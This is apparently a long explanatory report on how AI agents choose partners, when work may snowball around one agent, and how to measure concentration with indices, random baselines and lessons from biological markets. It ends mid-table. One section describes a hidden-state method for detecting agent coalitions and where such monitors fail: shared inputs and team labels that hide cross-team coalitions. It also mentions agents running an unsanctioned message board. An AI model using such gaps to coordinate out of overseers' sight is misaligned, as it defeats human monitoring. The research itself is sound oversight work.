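# Partner choice and snowballing coalitions among AI agents

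## What snowballing around a capable agent would mean

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with tools and instructions, that acts on its own over many steps to do a task such as booking a trip or repairing a codebase. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it. Agents now often work with other agents, and in some settings an agent has partner choice, meaning that it decides whom it works with and whom it leaves. When many agents have partner choice, many of them may choose the agent that does the work best. Work brings that agent payment, information and reputation, so it may extend its lead and attract still more partners. Snowballing is growth in which each new partner makes the next one more likely to join.

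The worry about snowballing is part of a wider concern that people can't judge a population of agents by judging each member separately. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that agents that are each aligned, meaning they act in line with human values, do not necessarily form an aligned collective. Snowballing would be a mild-looking example. Every agent could sensibly choose the best partner available, and the population could still end up depending on a single agent and its operator.

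Partners can gather around an agent without forming a group. In a network where each link joins two agents that work together, a hub is an agent that a large share of the others work with or depend on. Its partners may have nothing else in common and may never hear of one another, as when forty small firms use the same accountant. A coalition is a tighter arrangement, in which agents act together and share what they gain, to the exclusion of others. *Internet of Agentic AI* (2026), a formal model of agents spread across many institutions and machines, separates the network from the coalitions. A graph records which platforms can communicate, and coalitions form over that graph. Counting links in a real population will identify the hubs, but it will not show whether a hub's partners have a common aim, split their gains or turn outsiders away.

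### The loop and what it needs

Put as a loop, the claim has four steps.

1. Other agents choose a capable agent more often than they choose its rivals.
2. Those choices bring it resources, information or authority.
3. The gains make it more capable, or just more visible.
4. Other agents then choose it still more often.

All four conditions must hold. If the second fails, a popular agent gains nothing from being popular, and if the third fails, its popularity levels off. The claim also combines three questions that can have different answers: whether partners concentrate at all, whether they concentrate on the most capable agent, and whether their choices give that agent power. Concentration is capability-aligned when the agents at the centre are the best at the task, and capability-misaligned when they are no better than the rest, or worse.

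In the first step, the choosing agents have to notice the capable agent among the candidates, recognise that it is better, and weigh this above price, habit or an appealing description. Biologists' research on partner choice, economists' research on matching, and direct experiments with language models all bear on how well choosers do this, and one of the experiments gives reason for doubt. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had a recruiting agent pick one of six candidates, and told it that all six had the same model, tools, speed and cost. Only the personality descriptions differed. Over 150 trials, the agent picked the candidate described as conscientious 68.7% of the time and never picked three of the six. Its favourite changed with the task (it picked the candidate described as open for every creative one), so it seems to have read the descriptions as signs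 of fit. Still, its choices were heavily concentrated even though the candidates did not differ in capability.

An agent that others choose also gains resources. On a marketplace it earns a fee for each job, and in a team it sees more of the problem than the agents that consult it. There is decent evidence that stronger agents do well once they are in a deal. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes Project Deal, a week-long market in December 2025 in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, let Claude agents buy and sell for 69 of its employees. In some runs, each person was equally likely to get a stronger or a weaker model. Sellers with the stronger model earned more for the same items, and buyers with it paid less. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. In *Virtual Agent Economies*,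 Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that such gaps could widen as agents bargain far more often than people do.

Those runs don't quite demonstrate the loop, though, because they assigned agents at random, so the gains came from bargaining skill rather than popularity. A strong bargainer is also a poor choice of counterpart, and an agent that could see what it would lose in the deal should look elsewhere, although the employees with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Agents have more reason to choose a capable teammate, since they share in what it adds. A more capable agent may also have more authority within a group. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when different models in a group disagree, the group tends to adopt the stronger model's view, but its experiments cover questions without a correct answer and do not vary who is connected to whom. Whether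 a hub can dictate terms to its partners depends on what they would get if they left.

The gains must also reach the agent. On a marketplace, the fee usually goes to the operator, who may or may not spend it on a better model, so this step of the loop depends on a human decision.

Visibility is much easier to gain than the other outcome in the third step. It grows almost automatically on platforms that score their members. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the reputation points, sorted feeds and leaderboard on Moltbook, a social network that opened to AI agents in January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measured inequality there with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member has everything. It was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes, and accounts that joined early received a disproportionate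 share of the attention. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a moderate correlation (0.43) between an agent's reputation points and its number of followers, and interpreted this as a sign that agents attach themselves to others with a proven record. The correlation could equally arise because an agent with more followers has more readers to upvote it.

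Becoming more capable is harder, because doing a job does not by itself retrain the model underneath an agent. The agent can gain notes, data and contacts, and its operator can buy it computing power and tools. But a rival's operator can often rent the same model, which would erase any lead based on the model alone.

The loop closes only if other agents notice the improvement and respond strongly enough to outweigh slower replies, higher prices and rivals that catch up. Much depends on exposure, which is how often an agent is presented to others as a possible partner. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, grew networks of 100 language-model agents and found that types of agent that were already prominent drew more new links, a pattern called preferential attachment. In some of the networks, the smaller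 or older models were the most central. But an administrator introduced the agents to each other and favoured types that had already attracted more communication. The agents decided only how strongly to connect once they had met, so part of the advantage of being prominent was built into the rules. Theory on network growth helps to predict when such an early lead lasts, and records of live agent populations show whether lopsided networks occur outside the laboratory.

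### Where agents choose partners in 2026

The most common setting is probably the orchestrator, an agent that splits a task into parts and recruits other agents to do them. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes one in the company's coding tool. A lead session decides how many teammates to start and launches them without asking the user to confirm. It hands out tasks, and a teammate that finishes early can claim the next one. The user can instead specify the number of teammates, their roles and the model each one runs on, and an organisation can restrict which models are available. The feature is experimental and off by default.

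So the lead can decide how many teammates to have and what roles to give them, but it has very little choice among competing candidates, since every candidate is another instance of Claude. Little carries over between sessions, because the software removes the team's membership file when the session ends and a teammate that did well has no public record for the next lead to consult. A single session may well have a hub, since the lead is one by design, but the third step of the loop has almost nothing to build on.

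Marketplaces supply what orchestrators of this kind lack. On 30 June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a test version of OKX AI, where agents can hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) reports that human builders list agents, define their services and set the prices, while agents post jobs, find other agents to do them and pay on delivery. The platform handles the payments and gives each agent one lasting identity that gathers reputation across every kind of job. OKX says this shared identity sets it apart from other marketplaces. It would also let an agent's lead in one line of work carry over into the next. All this comes from launch-day announcements, which show what agents are allowed to do on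 the platform but not how often they do it.

The term "agent marketplace" can also refer to a site where only the companies hiring agents make choices. On Agentalent.ai, which the software company Monday.com launched in March 2026, companies post roles, review the available agents and select one, according to Constellation Research's *Monday launches AI agent marketplace* (2026). Many companies could still choose the same agent, but the cause would be the buyers' habits, so a remedy aimed at the agents would not address it.

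In shared workspaces, where agents and often people see the same board or thread, several participants tend to share the choice of who does what. *Treadstone* (2026) presents a workspace for data analysis in which every agent scores, from 0 to 10, how valuable its own contribution to a user's question would be. The highest scorer answers first. The others then score themselves again and respond only if they pass a threshold that depends on their role. A user can bypass the scoring by naming an agent. Agents can also name one another to pass work along, which is the only point at which one agent picks another. An agent that overrates itself would answer more often than it should. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, more of the choice is settled in conversation. The people and agents on a team agree who does what, and the people set the goals and review the output.

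Agents can also improvise a workspace. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an unsanctioned message board with about 1,200 agents. The founder's designated successor became a key coordinator, sending roughly 20% of all work assignments at first and about 5% later, as other coordinators grew more active. Baronchelli argues in *AI: the swarm is here* that agents with a common board can do without a commander, because the board makes each agent's discoveries available to all.

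Agents probably have the most freedom to choose partners on open networks such as the Pilot Protocol, where two agents must accept each other before they can exchange messages. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) analysed 626 agents on it in February 2026. Agents most often had 3 links, and the most connected agent had 39. That agent declared no capabilities, and many links joined agents that had registered at about the same time, which looks more like convenience than choosing partners for their abilities. However, Calin built the network, and a snapshot from a single day cannot show whether the most connected agent gained its links by snowballing.

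### Ten agents, one slightly better

Suppose ten agents on a marketplace clean up spreadsheets. Nine of them get 80 out of 100 jobs right, and the tenth, agent A, gets 85. Each sometimes has more work than it can handle and hires one of the others.

At first nobody has a record, so the agents hire at random and the work spreads evenly. They start to look at results after twenty jobs each, when a small edge in capability is still hard to see. Agent A should have about 17 successes and a typical rival 16, but any of the nine rivals could have a lucky run. In roughly two out of three such populations, at least one of them will have a better record than A. Even after two hundred jobs each, that still happens a little over a third of the time.

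Suppose A does come out on top. The marketplace lists agents by success rate, so five of the other nine begin to send A their spare work. The fees go to A's operator, who pays for a stronger model, and A keeps notes on how its five regular customers lay out their files. Its success rate climbs to 90 percent. Its lead over the rest has doubled from five points to ten, and the added five points came entirely from having customers. The four agents that held out now have a better reason to switch than the first five had. A human specialist would by now have a waiting list, and some of the work would go to others, but A's operator can start another copy of A to handle it.

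If agent B, one of the ordinary nine, had the lucky run, the outcome depends on how the marketplace ranks its listings. If it ranks by success rate, B's lead fades as further jobs bring its rate back towards 80. If it ranks by number of jobs completed, B stays on top because its total keeps rising however well or badly it works. B's operator may also reinvest the fees, in which case B becomes the best of the ten. An observer who arrived at that stage would find the most capable agent at the centre and might wrongly conclude that the others had picked it for its capability, when they had picked it for its lucky run, before it had improved.

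In both versions, the ten agents still deal with one another separately. A and its five regulars would form a coalition if they agreed to pass work only among themselves and split the fees. The four agents outside would then lose six possible partners at once, including five who are no better at spreadsheets than those four.

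## How to measure concentration among agents

To measure whether agents are gathering around one agent, an observer must first decide what to count. The obvious candidates are links, tasks, messages, money or computing power, and permissions, and the leading agent can differ depending on which is counted. Suppose that in the spreadsheet marketplace, agent A does one small job for each of the other nine agents, while agent B does five hundred jobs for a single customer. A has the most links, but B does most of the work and earns most of the fees.

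Tasks are probably the best place to start, because each one records a choice of partner. An unweighted count of links treats a single trial job the same as a year of steady work. Zhang and Krishnamurthy avoided this by giving each link three weights, for the amount of text exchanged, the number of rounds and the reasoning effort. They then compared the prominence of whole types of agent.

Messages sent and messages received need to be counted separately. *Let There Be Claws* found that no account on Moltbook ranked in the top twenty both for commenting on other accounts' posts and for attracting comments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that a few agents wrote a disproportionate share of the comments there, but that no agent received more than a small part of the total. Upvotes were much more concentrated than comments received, with 97 percent going to the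 top 1 percent of accounts, according to *Let There Be Claws*. Whether Moltbook has a dominant elite therefore depends on whether one counts upvotes or comments received.

An agent's position in the network can matter more than its number of links. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) linked Moltbook agents that had reacted to the same post or comment within minutes of each other. The top 1 percent of agents had 12 percent of the links but 46 percent of the betweenness, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others. An agent on such a route could pass information on or hold it back. Agents can react to the same post without working together, so these figures describe attention better than partnership.

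Permissions are the hardest to add up. Money and computing power have units, but access to a calendar and authority to make payments can't sensibly be added together. It is more useful to list what each agent may do on behalf of others, and mark anything that only one agent can do, than to calculate a total.

### Agent, model and operator

Whatever they count, analysts should count it separately by agent, by underlying model and by operator. A thousand agents can share the work evenly and still all run on one model, so one faulty update affects them all. They can also all belong to one operator, who collects all the fees and can give every agent the same instruction.

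Agent products are already concentrated when counted by the model they run on. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agent products and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. They warn that a price change, an outage or a safety regression in one family could affect many products at once. Nine of the 30 let users choose between model providers, so the analyst should record which model did each job instead of inferring it from the product's name.

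Measuring concentration by agent is useful even when all the agents run the same model and concentration by model is therefore at its maximum. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran groups of 8 to 512 agents that all had the same model, prompt and tools. Work still concentrated in a small subset of agents, and more so in larger groups. Since the agents started out identical, greater capability can't explain why some of them ended up doing more of the work.

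Operators are harder to identify than models. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site's exposed database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Mukherjee and colleagues found that one X account had 2,328 of the 11,874 agents in their data, including all ten whose posts attracted the most discussion. No other account had more than four agents. They attribute the account to the platform's founder, who they say created many agents for maintenance and testing.

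Agents can register on blockchains under the ERC-8004 standard, where the closest proxy for an operator is a wallet. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that the top 1 percent of wallets owned 58.5 percent of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9 percent on Base, but only 12.1 percent on a third chain, BSC. Wallet counts can overstate or understate concentration. One account associated with a platform received 6,975 new agent identities and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses, so it was more a distributor than an owner. An operator can also spread its agents over many wallets. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that copying an agent costs almost nothing and that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct entities. A marketplace can measure concentration better than an outsider because it knows which agents pay out to the same bank account.

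### Four indices

The simplest index is the largest agent's share. If agent *i* holds an amount xᵢ of whatever the analyst is counting, its share is sᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + … + xₙ), and the index is the largest sᵢ. This index is easy to explain, but it ignores how the rest is divided among the other agents. An agent with 40 percent of the work is in a very different position if it has one rival with 39 percent than if it has sixty with 1 percent each.

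The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) takes in the whole population by adding up the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares, so large shares count disproportionately. With shares in percent, it runs from near 0 to 10,000, when one agent has everything. If a thousand equally busy agents run on one model, the index is 10 when counted by agent and 10,000 when counted by model. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the index does not capture positions in the network or the alliances its members might form.

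The Gini coefficient measures inequality by comparing every agent with every other. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of a decentralised AI network, gives it in this form, where x̄ is the average holding:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient's weakness is that it depends heavily on which agents are counted. If ten agents share the work equally, the Gini is 0. Registering ninety more agents that do nothing raises it to 0.9, although the same ten agents still do the same work and the HHI stays at 1,000. Idle registrations are common. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* classed only 3 to 15 percent of registered agents as functional, depending on the chain. The Gini is also 0 when two agents each do half the work, even though the work is then more concentrated than when ten agents share it.

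The two indices can therefore suggest different levels of concentration in the same data. Among companies that make or adapt AI models, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports a Gini of 0.873, which looks extreme, but an HHI of only 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing 1 by that HHI gives about 28, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. Both figures are right because most of the 1,204 companies had very few ties, but no single company came close to dominating the rest.

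None of these three indices deals with decisions. Where agents vote, for example on which answer a group should give, an agent's power depends on how often its vote changes the result. An agent is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without it. If ηᵢ is the number of groups to which agent *i* is critical, the Banzhaf index is

βᵢ = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of groups that the other agents could form, including the empty one. To get an agent's share of all the power, divide ηᵢ by the sum of everyone's η instead.

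Suppose four agents hold 49, 17, 17 and 17 percent of the votes, and 51 percent wins. The largest agent cannot win alone, but it wins with any one or two of the others. It is critical to all six of those groups, because each would lose without it. It is not critical to the group of all four, because the three small agents reach 51 percent without it. Each small agent is critical to two groups, its pair with the largest agent and the group of three small agents. The largest agent therefore has 6 of the 12 critical positions, or half the power.

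If the largest agent then takes one percentage point from each of the other three, it has 52 percent and wins alone. This gives it all the power but raises the HHI by only 6 percent.

| Votes, with 51 needed | HHI | Gini | Banzhaf power of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 17, 17, 17 | 3,268 | 0.24 | one half |
| 52, 16, 16, 16 | 3,472 | 0.27 | all |
| 49, 34, 17 | 3,846 | 0.21 | one third |

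The last row shows why the operator matters here too. It repeats the first population, except that two of the small agents have the same operator and vote together. Any two of the three blocs can now win, so each has a third of the power. The HHI is higher than when one agent controlled everything, but the largest agent has less power.

The Banzhaf index can only be calculated with a known voting threshold, and it treats every possible group as equally likely, including groups of agents that would never cooperate. Abeltino and colleagues add that such indices suit single, isolated votes, and that different indices can give the same member different scores. The index doesn't apply to most agent marketplaces, because nobody votes in them.

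All four indices also describe a single moment. HHI could hold steady whether one agent keeps its lead for months or the lead changes hands every week, but only the first would fit a snowball. The analyst should therefore record which agent leads as well as the index. To find out whether partners are concentrating on the most capable agent, the analyst also needs a separate test of capability, preferably from before any agent had a lead, so that a lucky run like agent B's is not mistaken for capability.

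### How much inequality chance produces

Some agents will receive more tasks than others even if no agent prefers any partner. Suppose 100 agents each give one task to a partner they pick at random. About 37 of them will receive nothing, the busiest will usually get four or five, and the Gini coefficient will be about 0.5. If each agent gives out ten tasks instead, the Gini will be a little under 0.2, and with a hundred tasks each it will be about 0.06. A Gini of 0.5 is therefore very strong evidence of concentration when each agent gives out a hundred tasks, but unremarkable when each gives out only one.

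The remedy is to simulate the comparison with the same agents, each making as many choices as it really made, but with partners drawn at random. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often the simulated index is as high as the real one. If a marketplace shows only ten candidates for each search, the simulation should draw from those ten. Otherwise a researcher may attribute inequality to the agents' choices when it came from which candidates the marketplace showed.

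Comparing a result with a random baseline can change its interpretation. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, and calls this extreme. In the population above with one task each, the busiest tenth would receive about 30 percent by chance, so how extreme Moltbook's share is depends on the number of interactions per agent. The same paper also compared the sizes of Moltbook's communities with a random baseline and found them more equal than the baseline.

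Concentration is hard to measure precisely in small populations. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) studied a competition with 22 seats and found a Gini coefficient of 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.72) for scores after the arena's taxes and refunds, and 0.745 (0.57 to 0.84) for a cruder count of activity. With so few agents, either scores or activity could be the more unequally distributed.

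Comparing concentration with a random draw accounts for luck, but not for agents with similar tastes independently choosing the same thing. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) separates this effect from social influence by measuring how 13 populations of language-model agents divided their choices among 48 songs. The average Gini was already 0.446 when the agents chose independently, and it rose to 0.706 under weak social influence and 0.794 under strong influence. Only the increase can be due to agents following one another. Unlike a partner, a song can't improve or run out of time as it becomes popular, but the design would also work for partner choice. Researchers could let one set of agents choose partners without seeing anyone's popularity, let another set see it, and compare the concentration in each.

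### Coalitions inside the models

Coalitions and hubs require different kinds of evidence. Similar behaviour is not enough to show that agents form a coalition, because similar training can also make agents behave alike. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, look for coalitions in the agents' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally before producing its output. They use "coalition" more loosely than this report does, for any set of agents whose hidden states depend more on one another than on outsiders' hidden states.

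Their method has three steps.

1. Record each agent's hidden states over many episodes or prompts.
2. For every pair of agents, estimate the mutual information, which is how much knowing one agent's hidden state reduces uncertainty about the other's. This gives a graph in which strongly dependent agents have heavy links.
3. Split the graph in two where the connection is weakest.

The third step is spectral partitioning. For two sides S and T, let cut(S, T) be the total weight of the links between them, and vol(S) the total link weight of the agents in S. A good split makes this quantity small:

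cut(S, T) / vol(S) + cut(S, T) / vol(T)

Dividing by the volumes stops the method from cutting off a single poorly connected agent. Checking every split would take too long in a large population, so the method computes the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's normalised Laplacian matrix. This eigenvector assigns each agent a number, and the number's sign determines the agent's side. The analyst can then split each side again to find smaller groups. If the average link within the sides is hardly heavier than the average link between them, there is probably no coalition.

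Berg and his co-authors first tested this method on twelve small neural networks that learned by trial and error. The networks formed three groups of four, each containing two pairs, and earned rewards for matching their partners' actions. The first split kept every group whole in four of five runs, and further splits found all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups halfway through training, rewards soon returned to normal, but the method identified the new groups in all five runs.

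In the most persuasive test, there was no coalition to find. Twelve agents each learned separately to copy one of three fixed rules, without messages or shared rewards. Agents with the same rule agreed 98.4 percent of the time, and two standard methods based only on behaviour detected three perfect coalitions. The hidden-state method correctly found no meaningful boundary.

The method succeeded only because each agent received its own random input during the measurement. When the agents received the same inputs, false groups appeared. This is a serious problem outside the laboratory, where agents often read the same message board or work on the same files. It also weakens the earlier tests, in which members of a group received a common target signal as part of their input. Some of the dependence the method detected may have come from that signal rather than from the agents adapting to one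 another.

The second domain was a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with no interacting agents. The model read sentences about four people, and its hidden states at their names stood in for agents. The method found the right teams in all five sets of prompts when the sentences described two teams, and still did when they described only who worked with whom. But when explicit team labels contradicted the described interactions, the method followed the labels every time. A monitor might therefore detect the teams named in a group's instructions and miss a coalition between members of different teams.

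Berg and colleagues suggest using the method to flag groups for closer inspection, which seems about right. Even flagging requires the hidden states of every agent under study. An operator running an open-weight model on its own machines can record them, but a customer who rents a closed model generally receives only its output. If a coalition included agents running on GPT and Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to supply the data.

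## Who gets chosen: lessons from evolution and matching

Animals, plants and people choose partners too, and research on their choices helps predict when a population of agents will gather around one member. In *Biological Markets* (1994), Noë and Hammerstein compared many natural partnerships to trade between two classes, such as employers and employees. Ants guard caterpillars in exchange for nectar, and male scorpionflies feed insects to females in exchange for mating. Neither side can take what it wants by force, so a trader that wants a particular partner has to offer more than its rivals, which biologists call outbidding.

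Noë and Hammerstein illustrate this with an imaginary snake that guards a nest in the desert and an imaginary bird that shades it. The bird needs the snake's protection to breed. It can lay six eggs, but loses one of them if it grows a short tail and three if it grows a long one. Four of the snake's eggs survive if the bird's tail is short, six if it is long, and two if there is no bird. When only one bird applies, the snake does best to accept it whatever its tail, so the bird grows a short one and keeps five eggs. When two birds apply, the snake can pick the one with the longer tail. Each bird then does better with a long tail whatever the other grows, so both grow long tails. Each has an even chance of the nest, worth three eggs on average, but has lost three eggs to its tail whether or not it is chosen, so on average it gains nothing. The second bird gives no better shade than the first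 and helps the snake only by giving it an alternative.

With many traders, how hard suppliers work depends on how many of them there are for each chooser. Suppose a supplier gains 8 from a deal if it makes little effort and 4 if it makes a lot, and choosers take the best offer available. A supplier that works hard when others don't is sure of a deal, and so of gaining 4. With fewer than two suppliers per chooser, a lazy supplier gets a deal more than half the time, so it gains more than 4 on average and laziness persists. With more than two, working hard becomes the better choice. Female scorpionflies respond to numbers similarly, rejecting males with small prey when many males have prey to offer and accepting any prey when few do.

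A popular partner can lose some of its advantage when a rival appears, as an experiment with wild vervet monkeys shows. In *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009) let a low-ranking female supply food to her whole group, and the others began to groom her more relative to the grooming she gave them. When the researchers let a second female supply food too, the first lost roughly half of her gain within a few trials, according to Noë's *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?* (2016). The experiment had only four providers in two groups, but the pattern was the same in both groups. The first female was still as good at providing food as before, so a forecast for an agent marketplace should account for close rivals as well as the leader's ability.

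All this assumes that choosers can compare offers with little effort. When each comparison takes a lot of effort, Noë and Hammerstein found that a market can also settle into a state where choosers accept anything and suppliers make little effort, almost regardless of how many suppliers there are. AI agents can easily read a thousand listings, but listings are advertisements and can be exaggerated or false. A chooser has to see an agent do real jobs to find out how good it is. In the spreadsheet marketplace, agent A's five-point lead was still easy to miss after each agent had done two hundred jobs. A chooser in that position could reasonably stay with an adequate partner, and then the snowball would never start.

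### Ability and willingness

Barclay (2013) writes in *Strategies for cooperation in biological markets, especially for humans* that a partner's market value depends on both its ability and its willingness to provide benefits. The snowball claim is about ability. If choosers care more about willingness, they may still gather around one agent, but it would be one that is generous, cheap or honest, and not necessarily the most able.

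In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) tested whether people prefer a richer partner or a fairer one. Some players had $2.50 and others $0.50, and each gave a stranger either half or a fifth of their money. Then 489 other people saw what two of these players had done and picked one to receive money from in the next round. When wealth was unlikely to change and both players had been equally fair or equally stingy, 84 to 90 percent of those with a preference picked the richer one. When the richer player was stingy and the poorer one fair, 57 percent picked the poorer one, although the richer one would have paid more on average (46 cents against 35). A split that close to even could be chance. When rich and poor had a 50 percent chance of swapping places, 86 percent chose the fair player, who would then also have paid more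 on average.

Ability mattered a lot when partners were equally willing, and less when it might not last. *Developmental Patterns in Cooperative Contexts* found something similar in children, who preferred cooperators with more resources to those with fewer, although having more resources did not make a free rider more appealing. An AI agent's ability can change overnight if its operator switches the underlying model. Choosers who have seen this happen a few times should give more weight to an agent's terms and its record of honesty.

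The evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Raihani and Barclay cite a study of Martu hunters in Australia's Western Desert, where the hunters with the most central positions and the most hunting partners were those who shared a larger proportion of their catch, not those who caught the most. Chimpanzees seem to choose partners for ability. In an experiment described in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, they used past experience to choose the more effective of two helpers and opened a door for it. But when they could get the same food alone, they did so as often as they worked with a partner.

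Ability can even count against a partner. Male ruffs, a kind of shorebird, hold small territories on a mating ground and tolerate a second male that helps to attract females. They usually accept the palest males, which are also smaller, and take males of intermediate colour only where pale ones are scarce. Noë and Hammerstein suggest that a visibly inferior helper is safer because it is less likely to try to take over. The operator of an AI agent could similarly worry that if it sends its customers' work to a stronger rival, the rival might keep the customers.

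Marketplaces can also change how much willingness matters. Animals have no courts, so a trade between them lasts only if each side gains by keeping to it, as Hammerstein and Noë (2016) explain in *Biological trade and markets*. A marketplace that releases payment only on delivery partly replaces a court. Its customers can worry less about being cheated and focus more on who does the job best, so secure payment probably makes coalitions more likely to snowball around the most capable agent.

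### The competition to be chosen

Individuals can compete to be more generous than their rivals in order to attract partners, which the biologist Gilbert Roberts called competitive altruism. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (2024) describes an experiment by Barclay and Willer in which two people could each donate up to $10. The researchers doubled the donations and split them equally between the two, and a third person then teamed up with one of them. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* reports that people give more when the third person can choose between them than when partners are fixed or random.

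This result does not always hold. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022), players invested no more when an observer could choose them than when the observer could only watch. One possible reason is that chosen players received fresh money in the earlier experiments but might receive nothing in this one. That would fit the second step of the snowball loop, in which being chosen has to bring resources. Without them, operators have little reason to compete for partners.

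Over many generations, choosiness and cooperation can each increase the other. John McNamara and colleagues modelled a population in which each individual had a fixed level of cooperation and a fixed minimum that it would accept from a partner. Individuals left partners who fell below their minimum, but finding new ones reduced their fitness. The University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy* explains that leaving is worthwhile only if better partners exist and there is enough time left to benefit from one. When both conditions hold, choosy individuals do well, uncooperative ones keep losing their partners, and cooperation can grow in a population that began with almost none.

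Partner choice can support cooperation even when many individuals don't use it. In simulations for *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015), cooperation averaged 88 percent even though only about half of the population used partner choice. Partner choice could likewise affect a population of AI agents even if many of them accepted any partner.

The competition can go too far. Geoffroy, Baumard and André (2019), in *Why cooperation is not running away*, found that when changing partners costs nothing, cooperation rises until its cost cancels its whole benefit. A simple case shows how. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 10 to one's partner, and making x units costs x²/2, so that each extra unit costs more than the last. If two partners both make x units, each gains

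10x − x²/2

The partners' combined profit is highest when both make 10 units, and each then gains 50. But a chooser does not pay its partner's costs, so it prefers a partner who makes 11. If it loses nothing by leaving, it can keep looking for one. Anyone still offering 10 then has no partner and gains nothing, while offering 11 still brings a decent profit. The same pressure raises offers to 12, 13 and so on, until they reach 20 units. Each partner then receives 200 and spends 200, so, like the two birds with long tails, they would do just as well alone.

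In practice the rise may stop sooner. Animals can die while they search, which makes leaving a partner riskier. The individuals looking for a partner also tend to be less cooperative than average, because cooperative ones stay in their partnerships longer.

The more fundamental reply, also from Geoffroy and colleagues, is that the runaway case depends on everyone demanding the same from a partner, however much or little they offer. Suppose instead that individuals demand more when they offer more, so that extra effort brings a partner who also makes extra effort. Someone who makes 11 units accepts only a partner who also makes 11, and gains 110 − 60.5 = 49.5. Someone who makes 9 can only get a partner who makes 9, and also gains 49.5. Both would be better off at 10, so effort settles at the level that is best for the pair.

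Which version applies to AI agents probably depends on whether both sides do the choosing. Two agents that must each accept the other as a teammate can match their standards to what they offer. A marketplace customer has no such reason to moderate its demands, because agents usually accept anyone who pays. Marketplace agents might therefore keep cutting prices, or using more computing power on each job, until they hardly profit from being chosen. An agent that outperforms its rivals would still keep some profit. If a correct spreadsheet is worth $1 to the customer, agent A's 85 percent success rate makes its average job worth 5 cents more than a rival's, so A can charge up to 5 cents more before customers would do better elsewhere. Those few cents per job could add up to a lot if A can take on everyone's jobs.

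### Six agents and their partners

Suppose six agents have abilities from 1 to 6, and we call each agent by its ability. When two agents work together, their output equals the product of their abilities, and they split it equally. Each agent wants a partner and can take only one.

Agents 6 and 5 most want to work with each other, so they pair up. Of those left, agents 4 and 3 prefer each other, which leaves agents 2 and 1 to form the last pair. This arrangement is stable because no two agents would both gain by leaving their partners for one another. Economists call it assortative matching. The top pair produces 30 and the bottom pair 2, so agent 6 earns fifteen times as much as agent 1 although it is only six times as able. Partner choice has made the population more unequal, but it has not produced a hub.

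Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, saw much the same thing in an experiment with 336 people in groups of eight. In each of 24 rounds, every participant had either 75 or 25 units and could put any amount into a pot shared with one partner. The researchers multiplied each person's contribution by either 1.7 or 1.3, depending on the person, and the partners split the total evenly. Two people who each had 75 units and the 1.7 multiplier could earn 127.5 units each by contributing everything. If one of them instead partnered with someone who had 25 units and the 1.3 multiplier, each could earn only 80.

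In the groups that could choose, people with both advantages worked together in 73 percent of rounds. People with neither advantage worked together in 67 percent of rounds but ranked their own type first in only 17 percent. They mostly ended up together because nobody else wanted them. The Gini coefficient for earnings was 0.44 with partner choice and 0.24 when the researchers assigned partners, while total earnings were about the same. Sorting widened the gap without any snowballing, since participants received the same number of units in every round regardless of past earnings. An analyst who finds rising inequality among agents should therefore check whether the leaders are still improving before attributing it to a feedback loop.

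Now suppose agent 6 can take several partners at once and work equally well with each, while the others can still take only one.

| Partners agent 6 can take | Who works with whom |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 with 5; 4 with 3; 2 with 1 |
| 2 | 6 with 5 and 4; 3 with 2; 1 has nobody |
| 3 | 6 with 5, 4 and 3; 2 with 1 |
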